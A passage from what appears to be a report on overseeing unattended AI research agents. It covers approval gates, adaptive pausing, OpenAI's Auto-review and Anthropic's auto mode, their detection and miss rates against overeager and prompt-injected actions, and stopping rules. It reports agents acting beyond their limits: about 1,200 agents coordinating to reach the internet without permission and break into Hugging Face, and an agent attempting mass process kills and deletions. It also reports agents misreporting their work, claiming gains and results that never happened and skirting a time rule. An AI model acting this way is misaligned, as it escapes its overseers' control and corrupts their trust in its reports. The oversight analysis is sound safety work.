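Suppose there are two candidates, χ = 1.5, and effort is equally productive in both places, with ψA = ψZ = 2. The expression inside the logarithm is 1.5 × 2 × 2 ÷ 2 = 3, so λ* is log(3) ÷ 2, or about 0.55, and the researcher should give the gate 55% of the available effort. With four candidates the share rises to 90%. With five the formula gives slightly more than 1, so the share is capped at 100%.

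A gate is not worth any attention when χ n ψA ≤ ψZ, because even the first minute spent there achieves no more than a minute of general oversight. In the two-candidate example, this happens if ψA falls to two thirds or below, perhaps because the reviewer lacks the expertise to judge that block. Zhu and colleagues present full autonomy as this special case of their model, so they do not claim that every stage needs a person.

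The formula has no term for how familiar the task is to the language model. Familiarity appears elsewhere in the theory as a quantity θ that scales the quality of every candidate. Since θ multiplies the result by the same amount however the researcher divides the effort, it doesn't affect the best division.

The familiarity of the task influences how much the gate achieves. In the two-candidate example, the best split makes the work about 2.5 times as good as it would be with no gate. If an acceptable study needs a quality of 10, ungated work on a familiar task might already reach 15, so the gate improves a study that would have passed anyway. On an unfamiliar task, the ungated work might reach only 5, and the gate raises it to about 12. The reviewer spends the same share of effort in both cases, but only in the second does the gate make an unacceptable study acceptable. This is why Zhu and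 colleagues expected the largest benefit on obscure data, and their Qing-dynasty register showed the widest gap.

That result is consistent with the theory but doesn't test the formula, because the experiment switched three gates on or off together and never varied the share of attention. Nobody has measured χ, ψA or ψZ for a real project. The role of χ is also hard to justify. A higher χ raises the gate's share because Zhu and colleagues assumed that the coordination burden is proportional to χ, yet one would expect candidates of similar quality to need less checking.

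The dependence on n is more plausible, as long as a person has to reconcile the candidates. For a night of autoresearch with about 100 candidates, the formula would assign all of the reviewer's attention to the gate, even though a fixed test already chooses among them. The formula is most useful where selecting among the outputs takes judgement, and it ignores what is lost while the run waits.

### Pausing only when the system is unsure

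A fixed gate stops the run whether or not anything is wrong. The alternative is to let the system decide when to ask. AutoResearchClaw's SmartPause feature estimates the system's uncertainty at each stage and pauses the run when that uncertainty passes a threshold. The threshold adapts to the researcher's past decisions, so the system pauses more often at stages where the researcher often overrides it and continues without asking at stages where the researcher nearly always approves.

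A reviewer overrides a step when it is wrong and they notice, so the override rate is roughly p × d. This rate is useful to learn but incomplete. A stage can have few overrides because the work is good or because the reviewer has stopped reading, and in the second case the system learns to ask less often when it shouldn't. The rate also doesn't measure L. In the deletion example, the reviewer would override 0.6% of requests, so there is a 74% chance that fifty in a row would pass without an override. A system that learned only from that record would stop asking about a step that can cost $10,000.

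Liu and colleagues measured the contribution of four parts of their system by removing them, but SmartPause was not among the four. Its effect on the quality of the papers is therefore unknown.

*Rethinking the AI Scientist* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for biological research that pauses for a wider set of reasons. The system works in cycles lasting minutes, in which it plans tasks, searches the literature or analyses data, and revises its hypothesis. In the semi-autonomous mode, a "continue research" agent then decides whether to start another cycle or ask the user.

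It pauses when findings contradict each other in a way that affects the main hypothesis, or when the same evidence supports competing conclusions. It also pauses when the user's question is ambiguous, or when the possible next steps lead in incompatible directions. More computing may not settle these choices. Two other triggers, a hypothesis that has become stable and another cycle that would add little, are closer to stopping rules. The last trigger is a large analysis that the user did not request, such as training a machine-learning model.

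Ordinary software could check for that last condition, because the size of a job is known before it starts. The other triggers all require a language model to judge its own progress. Weidener and colleagues limit the damage from bad judgement by ending the unattended stretch after five cycles by default, regardless of the agent's assessment. The fully autonomous mode has no checkpoints and a default cap of 20 cycles. Their evaluation covered only the component that analyses data, so it doesn't show whether the agent pauses at the right moments.

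**When self-assessment is good enough**

A simple calculation shows how well an adaptive system needs to detect its own mistakes. Suppose that 10 of 100 steps like the $400 training job are wrong, that the system flags 3 of those 10 and 9 of the 90 sound steps, and that the reviewer again catches 60% of the errors they see.

| | Pauses | Errors caught | Loss avoided | Net gain at $5 a pause | Net gain at $48 a pause |
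|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate at every step | 100 | 6 | $2,400 | $1,900 | −$2,400 |
| Pause only when flagged | 12 | 1.8 | $720 | $660 | $144 |

During the day, asking about everything works much better, because the system misses most of its own errors and questions cost little. At night, only the adaptive system comes out ahead. The daytime result also assumes that the reviewer reads the hundredth request as carefully as the first. If the number of requests lowers d to 0.2, asking about everything gains $300, and the adaptive system does better during the day too.

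At night, a pause pays for itself on average only if at least one in five flagged steps is wrong. One in four of the steps flagged by the system in the table is wrong. If it flagged steps at random, one in ten would be wrong, and pauses would lose money on average.

Some evidence suggests that current agents would struggle to meet this standard. Emami and colleagues encouraged an agent to ask questions, but it asked only one across ten tasks. Fixed tests are more dependable here because they don't rely on the agent to assess itself. For example, a rule could pause the run whenever all conditions score the same, as they did in AutoResearchClaw's cross-validation study.

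### Checkpoints at fixed places

Other designs build approval gates into the workflow. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) sets out eight points at which the person responsible for a scientific manuscript must give approval. They cover the scope, the literature, the method, the evidence, the claims, any decision to overrule an AI reviewer, each section of text and the final release. Every gate has "no-pass criteria", conditions that block progress. For example, a revision fails if it introduces a number that nobody can trace to a source, a supplied result or a record of an experiment. Language models may review the draft, but their verdicts are only advisory.

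Jha and colleagues tested how the system handles citations, using two commercial models and an automatic check against real papers. Under pressure to cover a topic fully, models without the rules invented up to 25% of their citations and never flagged missing evidence. With the rules, the same models invented none and flagged the gaps the researchers had planted.

In the test, the models could recognise missing evidence when their instructions defined it and specified what to do about it. When an adaptive system asks an agent to assess itself, a specific question, such as whether each number has a source, may therefore work better than asking how confident the agent feels. The test concerned written rules about evidence, so it does not show that the eight human approvals help.

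*Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes BLAZE, a system that keeps one continuous record linking hypotheses, plans, experiments, evidence and claims. To move to the next stage, a project must preserve the origin of each item, update the evidence, and pass either a quality check or human approval. If the evidence is insufficient or an objection remains unanswered, the project returns to an earlier stage for revision or more experiments.

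Going back has an advantage over a plain refusal in an overnight run, because it gives the agent something useful to do next. But without a limit on the number of returns, a project could keep failing the same check all night. Yao and colleagues say their case studies do not establish a general improvement in reliability, efficiency or quality. They have planned a randomized trial with 50 students to test whether AI feedback, adjusted for its reliability, helps people find major problems without raising more false concerns. The trial would provide a rare measurement of something close to d.

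Neither design accounts for when a step occurs or how much it costs. Paper Pilot would stop an overnight pipeline at the first of its eight gates, but most of those approvals do not need to happen at night. A person can approve the scope, literature and method before launch, and the evidence, claims and text the next morning. The agent can then run experiments overnight within the approved design, and only exceptions, such as a deletion or an unusually expensive job, have to wait or go on the parked list.

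A fixed gate is safer when L is very large because it does not rely on the agent's assessment of its own work. Adaptive pausing suits the many steps with moderate risk whose errors leave some visible sign.

### Research that improves AI systems

For most research, L has a limit, such as the budget, the dataset or the damage from a false paper. L is harder to bound for research that makes AI systems more capable, because a mistake can carry over into the next model and affect everything that model does. Several groups have therefore proposed that this work should always require human approval, without a calculation for each step.

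In 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, including Turing Award winners, proposed a red line. As *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) states it, no AI system should be able to improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance.

It is hard to say what would cross that line. In autoresearch, an agent tries about 100 changes to a language model's training in a night and keeps the minority that help, and nobody approves the individual changes. On a strict reading, each change it keeps is a violation, while on a lenient one, the person approved them all by starting the loop. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear what counts as meaningful approval.

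**Four safeguards without an approval gate**

The four proposals from Clymer and colleagues came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and policy. None is an approval gate. Two should be in place by the time AI agents automate most of a developer's internal research and engineering, which Clymer and colleagues define as the point at which losing the agents would hurt productivity more than laying off half of the software engineers and researchers. By then, developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, and have tools that detect serious misuse of computing power by their agents, such as an unauthorized training run.

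The other two safeguards should be in place by the time agents could quickly bring AI to catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. The first is that developers promptly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research. The second is security strong enough to stop people or AI systems from stealing the software.

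Detecting unauthorized training runs is more practical than approving every experiment. A company can compare the jobs on its machines with those it has authorized, and the person checking does not need to understand the research. This check would miss an authorized job that does something harmful, which is why the first safeguard requires a person who understands the research. Clymer and colleagues also recommend limiting each experiment's computing power and planning how to restrict or shut down agents that behave suspiciously.

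**Approval of models and workloads**

By September 2026, the work these proposals concerned was already under way. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision in August, up from 1% in March. Its authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz. The Greek publication Infocom reports that they signed in a personal capacity.

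In November, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which it defines as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) takes an investigation by METR as evidence that the company had already crossed that threshold.

Chan and colleagues would place approval at a different level from the single experiment. Governments could require independent evaluators to test an AI system before a company uses it internally, or could place auditors inside certain companies to supervise their research, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants. They also suggest requiring companies to meet certain conditions to continue, such as robust monitoring of automated research, and limiting how much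 capabilities may rise in a given period. Governments, companies and data centre operators would prepare ways to pause specific research workloads. GovAI's summary of the paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, includes the option to shut down high-stakes experiments.

The inequality from the start of this section helps explain the choice. A company makes few decisions to put a new model to work on its own research, and each can affect thousands of later experiments. Waiting several days for such a decision is easier to justify than waiting several minutes for one of those experiments. An outside evaluator also weighs the loss differently. The company bears all the losses from a delay and may fall behind a competitor, while other people would suffer much of the harm from a dangerous system. The company is therefore likely to underestimate L.

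Outside approval also has risks. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed powers to slow every company except a favoured one, and that delay postpones the benefits of AI. The 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D* (2026) were split on regulatory red lines, but almost all supported measures to make the work more transparent.

### When the approver cannot follow the work

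All of these proposals depend on the approver understanding what they are approving. If the approver does not, d is close to zero, and the gate will not be useful at any value of L that a company could realistically estimate. The gate may even do harm, because a signature makes the step look checked.

Agents already do so much work that checking it all is a practical problem. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. OpenAI later reported 5.7 days for October. At that rate, if each day of agent work took an hour to read, a researcher would need almost six hours a day to check it all.

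The ratio could become far worse. Chan and colleagues estimate that once agents reach expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Leading developers employ thousands of people. Chan and colleagues also expect staff to lose expertise as they withdraw from the work, so d could fall as L rises.

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows how hard it can be to follow agents' work even afterwards. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately. Instead, they coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Infocom reports that the independent investigators needed AI to analyse what had happened.

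An approver can still make some decisions without following the research. They can judge whether a job may spend $400, use a particular dataset or connect to the internet, and software can enforce the answer. Approving these limits keeps d high because the question is simple. It protects money, data and outside systems, but it cannot show whether an experiment is sound or a new model has a hidden flaw.

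For questions of that sort, a company can at least test whether its approvers understand what they sign by slipping requests with known faults into the queue and counting how many they refuse. If the approvers catch only one in twenty (d = 0.05), the company should stop counting their approvals as a safeguard.

The remaining disagreement is about whether AI should help with the checking. Clymer and colleagues say that developers should not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the September paper, argues in Infocom's report that monitoring agents already requires AI because people don't have the capacity to do it alone. Both can be right, in which case a company has to show that its AI monitors deserve trust or slow the research to a pace that people can follow. OpenAI has slowed down at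 least twice. In August it said that it had suspended some model training while it added security and monitoring, and it later suspended training of its most advanced models after finding more cases of problematic behaviour by agents.

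## Approval by a second model while people are away

Developers already use AI to decide whether an agent may run a particular command. Normally the harness prompts the user for approval, often dozens of times a day, and at night nobody answers. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each added a mode in which a second model approves or rejects the command instead. Both companies argue that this is safer as well as faster, because people judge these requests poorly even when they are at the screen.

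### Why frequent requests fail

By default, OpenAI's coding agent Codex stops for a person's approval whenever a command needs the network or writes outside the project folder. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways this fails. Some users approve commands they do not understand or are too tired to read. Others write standing exceptions that are far too broad. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command that began with "python", which covers almost any program the agent could write. Others switch to Full Access mode, where the sandbox blocks nothing.

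Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. About 62% have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. About half of command-line users have written rules that automatically allow some shell commands, and many of those rules allow anything run through Python or a similar interpreter.

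People who read every request might still approve 97% of them, since most commands are harmless. To test whether people were reading, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

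The experiment measures d, the chance that a reviewer notices an error. The example of the $400 training job used 60%. If d were 13.6%, reviewing that job would save $5.44 on average, barely more than the $5 cost of a daytime interruption, and if d were 5%, it would save $2. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk, and Anthropic published the result to justify a change to its product. Even so, the gap is very large. Combining the two kinds of review would have helped little, since the testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check let through.

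Developers who review code carefully are not much more careful than others when approving an agent's actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents. That difference could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to review approval requests less closely, and only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

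Human approval fails partly because requests don't always show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents' mishaps with files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

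More experienced users approve less and interrupt more. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new Claude Code users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%, where a turn is the agent's work between a user's message and its next stop. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. Under either interpretation, experienced users' way of supervising works only while they are awake.

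### How Auto-review handles a request

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. It changes who answers a request and leaves the agent's permissions as they were.

The agent works inside a sandbox. By default, it can read most files on the machine and change files in the project folder, but it cannot reach the network, according to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*. Actions within these limits run without review. To do anything else, such as download a dataset or write to another folder, the agent must request permission for that specific action.

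The request goes to a separate Codex agent whose only job is to decide whether the action should run. At launch, this reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, it receives the proposed action and a shortened transcript of the session, including the user's messages and relevant tool outputs, but not the main agent's private reasoning. It considers the likely damage and what the user asked for, so it can approve a risky command that the user explicitly requested. Trębacz and colleagues separate the two roles because training rewards the main agent for finishing the task, which creates pressure to treat a boundary as an obstacle to get around.

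If the reviewer refuses, it gives a reason, which the harness passes to the main agent with an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by another route. The agent must either find a materially safer way to proceed or stop and ask the user. The agent found an acceptable alternative after more than half of refusals in OpenAI's internal use, so a refusal while people are away often disrupts the run very little.

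Codex aborts the turn after the reviewer refuses three requests in a row, or ten of the last 50. This stopping rule is fixed in advance and applied by software, but only refused requests trigger it. It should rarely stop a run that is going normally. If the reviewer refuses 1% of ordinary requests and refusals are independent, the chance that any given three requests are all refused is one in a million. Real refusals probably cluster, because an agent may retry a refused request in several forms, but a halt is still good evidence that something unusual has happened.

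### What the approval and detection rates mean

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the system with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent continued in a safer way, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted a person. The proportions depend on the task and how the user set up the sandbox.

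The reviewer approved 99% of the 720 requests it received and refused seven. Judging from these figures whether it is safe or too lax requires knowing how many of the requests were harmful. If exactly seven were harmful and the reviewer refused those seven, it made no mistakes. If 70 were harmful, it approved at least 63 harmful requests. If none were harmful, all seven refusals were mistakes.

OpenAI also measured the reviewer's approval rate on a sample of requests that users had already approved, and it was 99.1%. Trębacz and colleagues present this as a measure of usability, and it shows that the reviewer would seldom block what users want to do. It is little evidence of safety, because it measures agreement with the same users whose attention OpenAI doubts.

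Requests known to be harmful are rare in OpenAI's own traffic, so Trębacz and colleagues measured detection largely on synthetic cases. The reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions, in which an agent goes beyond what the user wanted, for example by moving data, weakening security or doing something irreversible. It refused 99.3% of actions that resulted from prompt injection, where instructions hidden in outside material such as a web page redirect the agent. The 99.3% rate covers three categories of attack and falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though OpenAI considers most of the additional misses minor.

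A detection rate of 90.3% means that the reviewer misses about one overeager action in ten. If ten such requests arrive during a night, it will let one through on average. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.903¹⁰ ≈ 0.64

or nearly two in three, if the misses are independent. The halt after three refusals improves the odds when the harmful requests come one after another. The reviewer then has a 0.903³, or 74%, chance of refusing the first three and ending the turn before any harm is done. Ten harmful requests scattered among hundreds of ordinary ones would probably not trigger the halt.

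The reviewer's misses may well not be independent. If all ten requests come from the same misunderstanding, the reviewer could catch every one or miss every one. The calculation also assumes ten harmful requests, but OpenAI has not published how often such requests occur in real use. A miss rate of one in ten is tolerable if harmful requests are rare and their effects are easy to reverse, but it is much too high if the reviewer is the only protection for a dataset with no backup.

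### Anthropic's auto mode

Claude Code's equivalent is auto mode, which is now the default for interactive sessions. A classifier model, rather than the user, labels each action as allowed or blocked.

Auto mode checks more kinds of action than Auto-review. Reading files and editing those in the project folder usually need no check, but Auto mode sends most shell commands to the classifier, including many that Codex would run unreviewed inside its sandbox. Auto mode does not itself confine a command once the classifier has approved it, but users can run it together with a sandbox.

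The classifier also works from less information. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of earlier commands. It therefore judges the agent's actions rather than its account of them. But if the agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

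The version in that account checks commands in two stages. A fast filter blocks anything doubtful, then a slower check reasons about the blocked actions and releases those that look safe. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the second stage cut this to 0.4%. The second stage also released some dangerous actions, raising the share of 52 real overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. Because 17% of 52 is only nine actions, the true rate could plausibly be about 9% to 30%.

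Anthropic later reported better results, including the 89% detection rate in the study with paid testers. It also reported that, among real sessions its safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. The difference is consistent with the controlled study, but people may choose manual approval for riskier work, and a model graded the harm.

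These rates can't be used to rank the two products, because each company used its own test cases. In the one direct comparison, Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, ran 720 prompt injection attempts against each model. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, whereas 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that gap came from the underlying models. With no reviewer, the average success rate was 0.09% against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore prevented about 70% of the attacks that would have succeeded, while auto mode had almost none to prevent. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

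**What happens when nobody can answer**

The two products handle repeated blocks differently when nobody is there to answer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user. According to Anthropic's account of the first version, a run with no user interface would terminate at this point. According to its documentation from November 2026, if an unattended run cannot ask a person, the blocked action does not go ahead, but Claude keeps working. A Codex turn would end after the same three refusals.

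Long runs can also lose a user's instructions. If the user writes "don't push until I've reviewed it", the classifier blocks code pushes, but it rereads the instruction from the conversation each time. When the conversation gets too long, the harness condenses it, and the instruction can disappear. Anthropic advises users to write a deny rule, which software enforces, for any limit that has to hold.

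### Actions that no reviewer checks

Neither company claims that its reviewer is a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect this kind of system ever to provide one, and they warn that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Auto-review also doesn't monitor actions inside the sandbox, where 93% of the actions in OpenAI's snapshot took place. OpenAI acknowledges that an agent can still do harm there. This gap is larger for research than for ordinary programming, because an entire research project can fit inside the sandbox. Once Karpathy's autoresearch has its data, the whole loop runs on one machine, and the agent could spend eight hours building on a lucky result without requesting approval.

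In autoresearch, the evaluation code is in the same project folder as the training script. The default Codex sandbox would therefore let the agent edit it, even though Karpathy's instructions forbid this, and Claude Code would normally allow the edit without consulting the classifier. If the evaluation code were outside the folder, the agent would have to ask for approval to change it.

### Permission to act and the value of the research

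A permission reviewer has to judge whether the user authorized an action and how much damage it could do. It can usually judge both from the conversation and the command. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (small groups of programs on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran, and it didn't need information about the jobs' purpose to do so.

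Deciding whether research is worth continuing requires different information, such as the results so far, how noisy they are and what else the money could pay for. The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic have published measure whether a reviewer stops harmful actions and allows harmless ones, not whether it can recognise a pointless experiment. If an agent has permission to spend $400 and asks to run a training job that will produce no useful information, a reviewer that approves the job has done its own job correctly.

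Much of the work of supervising an agent falls outside a permission reviewer's job. Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervene. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Another 54% mentioned a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% said that the agent had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command, which is the problem Auto-review and auto mode are designed to address.

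*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Park and Choi in which an agent claimed an improvement in each of 54 cycles, although 56% of the measured changes were zero or negative. A gate that used the agent's own verdict to decide whether work continued accepted all 54, and performance fell 19% below the best level the agent had reached. A separate reviewer with access to the measurements might do much better, but the Sci∏vot results are a reason for caution, because most of the leading models there usually preferred the uncorrected plan.

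Human review is therefore more useful for plans than for individual commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of proposed plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of this gap exists because plans give people more to disagree with, but it also suggests that people still read a proposal when it contains a real choice. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists approval of a whole plan among the ways existing products reduce approval fatigue. Before an overnight run, the person can read the plan and settle anything ambiguous. This is especially useful with auto mode, which encourages Claude to keep working instead of asking for clarification. The second model can then review routine commands, while the few irreversible steps wait for the person's approval in the morning.

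This arrangement still does not determine when the run ends. In either product, an agent that stays within its permissions will not trigger the halt, however long it goes without making progress.

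## What a stopping rule has to say

A stopping rule can end an unproductive run only if someone other than the agent can tell whether the rule's condition has been met. For example, anyone can check a clock to apply "stop at 06:00", but "stop when the work is finished" leaves the agent to judge whether it is finished.

There are five common reasons to stop a run, and each needs its own rule. For example, a run can be well within its budget and still be producing nonsense. The table gives an invented rule for each reason, and lower scores are better.

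| Reason to stop | Vague wording | Checkable wording | How the checkable rule misfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has met the goal | Stop when the model is good enough | Stop when the score is 0.950 or lower in three repeat trainings | The score reaches the target, but the quality it stands for does not improve |
| A resource has run out | Don't spend too much | Start nothing new once less than $10 remains | It cuts off a run that was about to succeed |
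| Further work is unlikely to help | Stop if you are stuck | Stop after 30 experiments in a row without a new best score | It ends a slow search just before a breakthrough, or a lucky score resets the count |
| Something looks wrong | Watch out for odd results | Set aside any result that beats the best score by more than 0.050 | It holds back a real breakthrough and misses an error that gives a believable score |
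| A decision belongs to a person | Ask if you are unsure | Wait for approval before deleting data, publishing or changing the evaluation | It holds up a harmless deletion and misses a serious step that nobody listed |

### When an agent reports that it has finished

Many systems let the agent decide whether it has met the goal. In the fully autonomous mode of Weidener and colleagues' biology system, the research ends when the planning agent proposes no next steps or when it reaches the cap on cycles. The run therefore ends the same way whether the planner has answered the question or simply cannot propose another step.

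In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) replaced this kind of declaration with a certificate. For each claim in its final answer, the agent must cite the recorded tool result that supports the claim and state how it calculated the value. Ordinary code checks that the record exists and that the tool call succeeded and covered the right subject and dates. It then repeats the calculation. If any check fails, the agent has to keep working.

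To test this, Liu started agents at a point where they still lacked some of the evidence they needed. They stopped with an unsupported answer in 40 of 66 runs under an existing controller that accepts weaker signs of completion, and in none with the certificate. A language model that read the whole record accepted 18 of the 66 unsupported answers and kept 21 of 66 finished runs from ending. The certificate added about one turn and a quarter of a cent per run. With it, agents completed 97 of 132 tasks with supported answers, compared with 92 under the controller.

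The tasks were small lookups and calculations on synthetic data, where a person can list every required answer in advance. The certificate also only proves that an answer follows from the record, so AutoResearchClaw's paper with all-zero cross-validation results would probably pass.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines both ways a run can fail to stop at the right time. A "premature termination" is a run whose last output does not meet the end conditions in its instructions. A "termination miss" is a run in which the agent continues after giving its final answer. If the instructions contain no end conditions, nobody can test for a premature termination.

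### Predicting that more work will not help

Agents are poor at recognising that they are going to fail. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed agents' runs and asked the same models at each turn how much more budget they would need, or whether the task had become impossible. On runs that ended in failure, the models' predictions of success stayed above 70% even after 60% of the budget had been used, and the warnings came in the last fifth. Stopping whenever a model declared the task impossible still saved 28% to 64% of the tokens (the units of text that companies charge for) on failed runs, but it lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

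A separate monitor can make the prediction instead. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on finished coding runs with known outcomes. At the fifth step and every three steps after that, the monitor reads the agent's three latest actions and their results and estimates the risk of failure. The run ends if the estimate passes a threshold, which Liang and colleagues set so that the rule would stop at most 5% of successful runs in a calibration set.

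A threshold tuned on one kind of work can be far too strict on another. On one coding benchmark, the monitor stopped 1% of the runs that would have succeeded, but it caught only 5% of the failures. On a second benchmark, whose tasks use more resources, the monitor used the same threshold and stopped 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded, or 28%.

The rule still cut the cost per solved task on the second benchmark by 24%. That is a good trade for a company with thousands of interchangeable tasks, but a much less attractive one for a researcher with one overnight run. A stronger monitor can also cost more than it saves. Claude Opus 5 caught 32% of failures in one set of runs, but its fees raised the cost per solved task by about a third.

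### Faults that the final report hides

A rule for suspicious results needs more evidence than the agent's account of its work. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 800 unattended research runs and identified 45 patterns of failure in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. Many are not visible in the final report. For example, an agent may claim a result that its code does not produce, or describe a method that its logs show it never ran.

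Fei and colleagues compared two automated judges with human experts on 50 of the runs. A judge that could open the code, logs and data found 81% of the failures the experts had labelled, while a model that read only the transcript, in a single pass, found 64%. They conclude that current agents lack the habit of checking their output against their findings. A rule that requires the agent to stop if it notices a problem would rely on that missing habit.

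### Two agents that stopped with most of their money unspent

Limits on time and money keep a run from going on too long, but they don't keep it from ending too soon. The clearest evidence comes from two experiments in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, who call their method a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public and that the agent could not see. That paper's authors then graded the agent's answer as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

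One question was whether people can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal weights. The other was how to detect when shifts in the data have made a tabular-data model unreliable. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with $3,000 for model fees and separate credit for graphics processors. The time limit was 120 hours, which the researchers later extended by 24 hours.

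The experts rejected both papers, giving the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, thought its results came from choices made after the fact. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other, objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that none could work.

By the end, the personality agent had used just over a third of its model budget and the other agent about 40%, although each could check its spending and the time at any moment. One agent declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline without having met the goal, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again.

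The agents also got around a rule on time. Kirgis and colleagues had seen agents commit to an idea too quickly in pilot runs, so they required 48 hours of exploration before writing. But they let a subagent, a helper the main agent can call, waive the requirement if it judged the exploration sufficient. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent committed to its main finding 40 hours earlier than planned.

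Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a shorter account of the study, that the position they are known for in the debate on self-improving AI could have influenced the work. But the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted either paper, and the unspent budgets do not depend on anyone's opinion of the research.

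Forcing the agents to use their full budget would probably not have helped. Kirgis and colleagues expect that more time would have produced longer papers with the same central faults. Letting the agents give up honestly might have helped. They had to produce a paper, which may be why one of them turned its failed attempts into a claim that the task was impossible.

### Runs that spend too fast

When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, they added a loop that restarted the agent if it stopped while time and money remained. This agent used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money testing hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. The model and harness both differed from those in the original experiment, so the loop may not have caused the fast spending, but preventing an early stop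 did not make the agent pace its spending.

*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) asked agents to turn their abilities into cheap, reusable tools within a budget. In 21 of 60 runs, the agent ran out of money before submitting its work. In the same set of runs, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often declared the task complete early on. Some agents did substantially better when the researchers let them go over budget, but most of the shortfall in quality remained.

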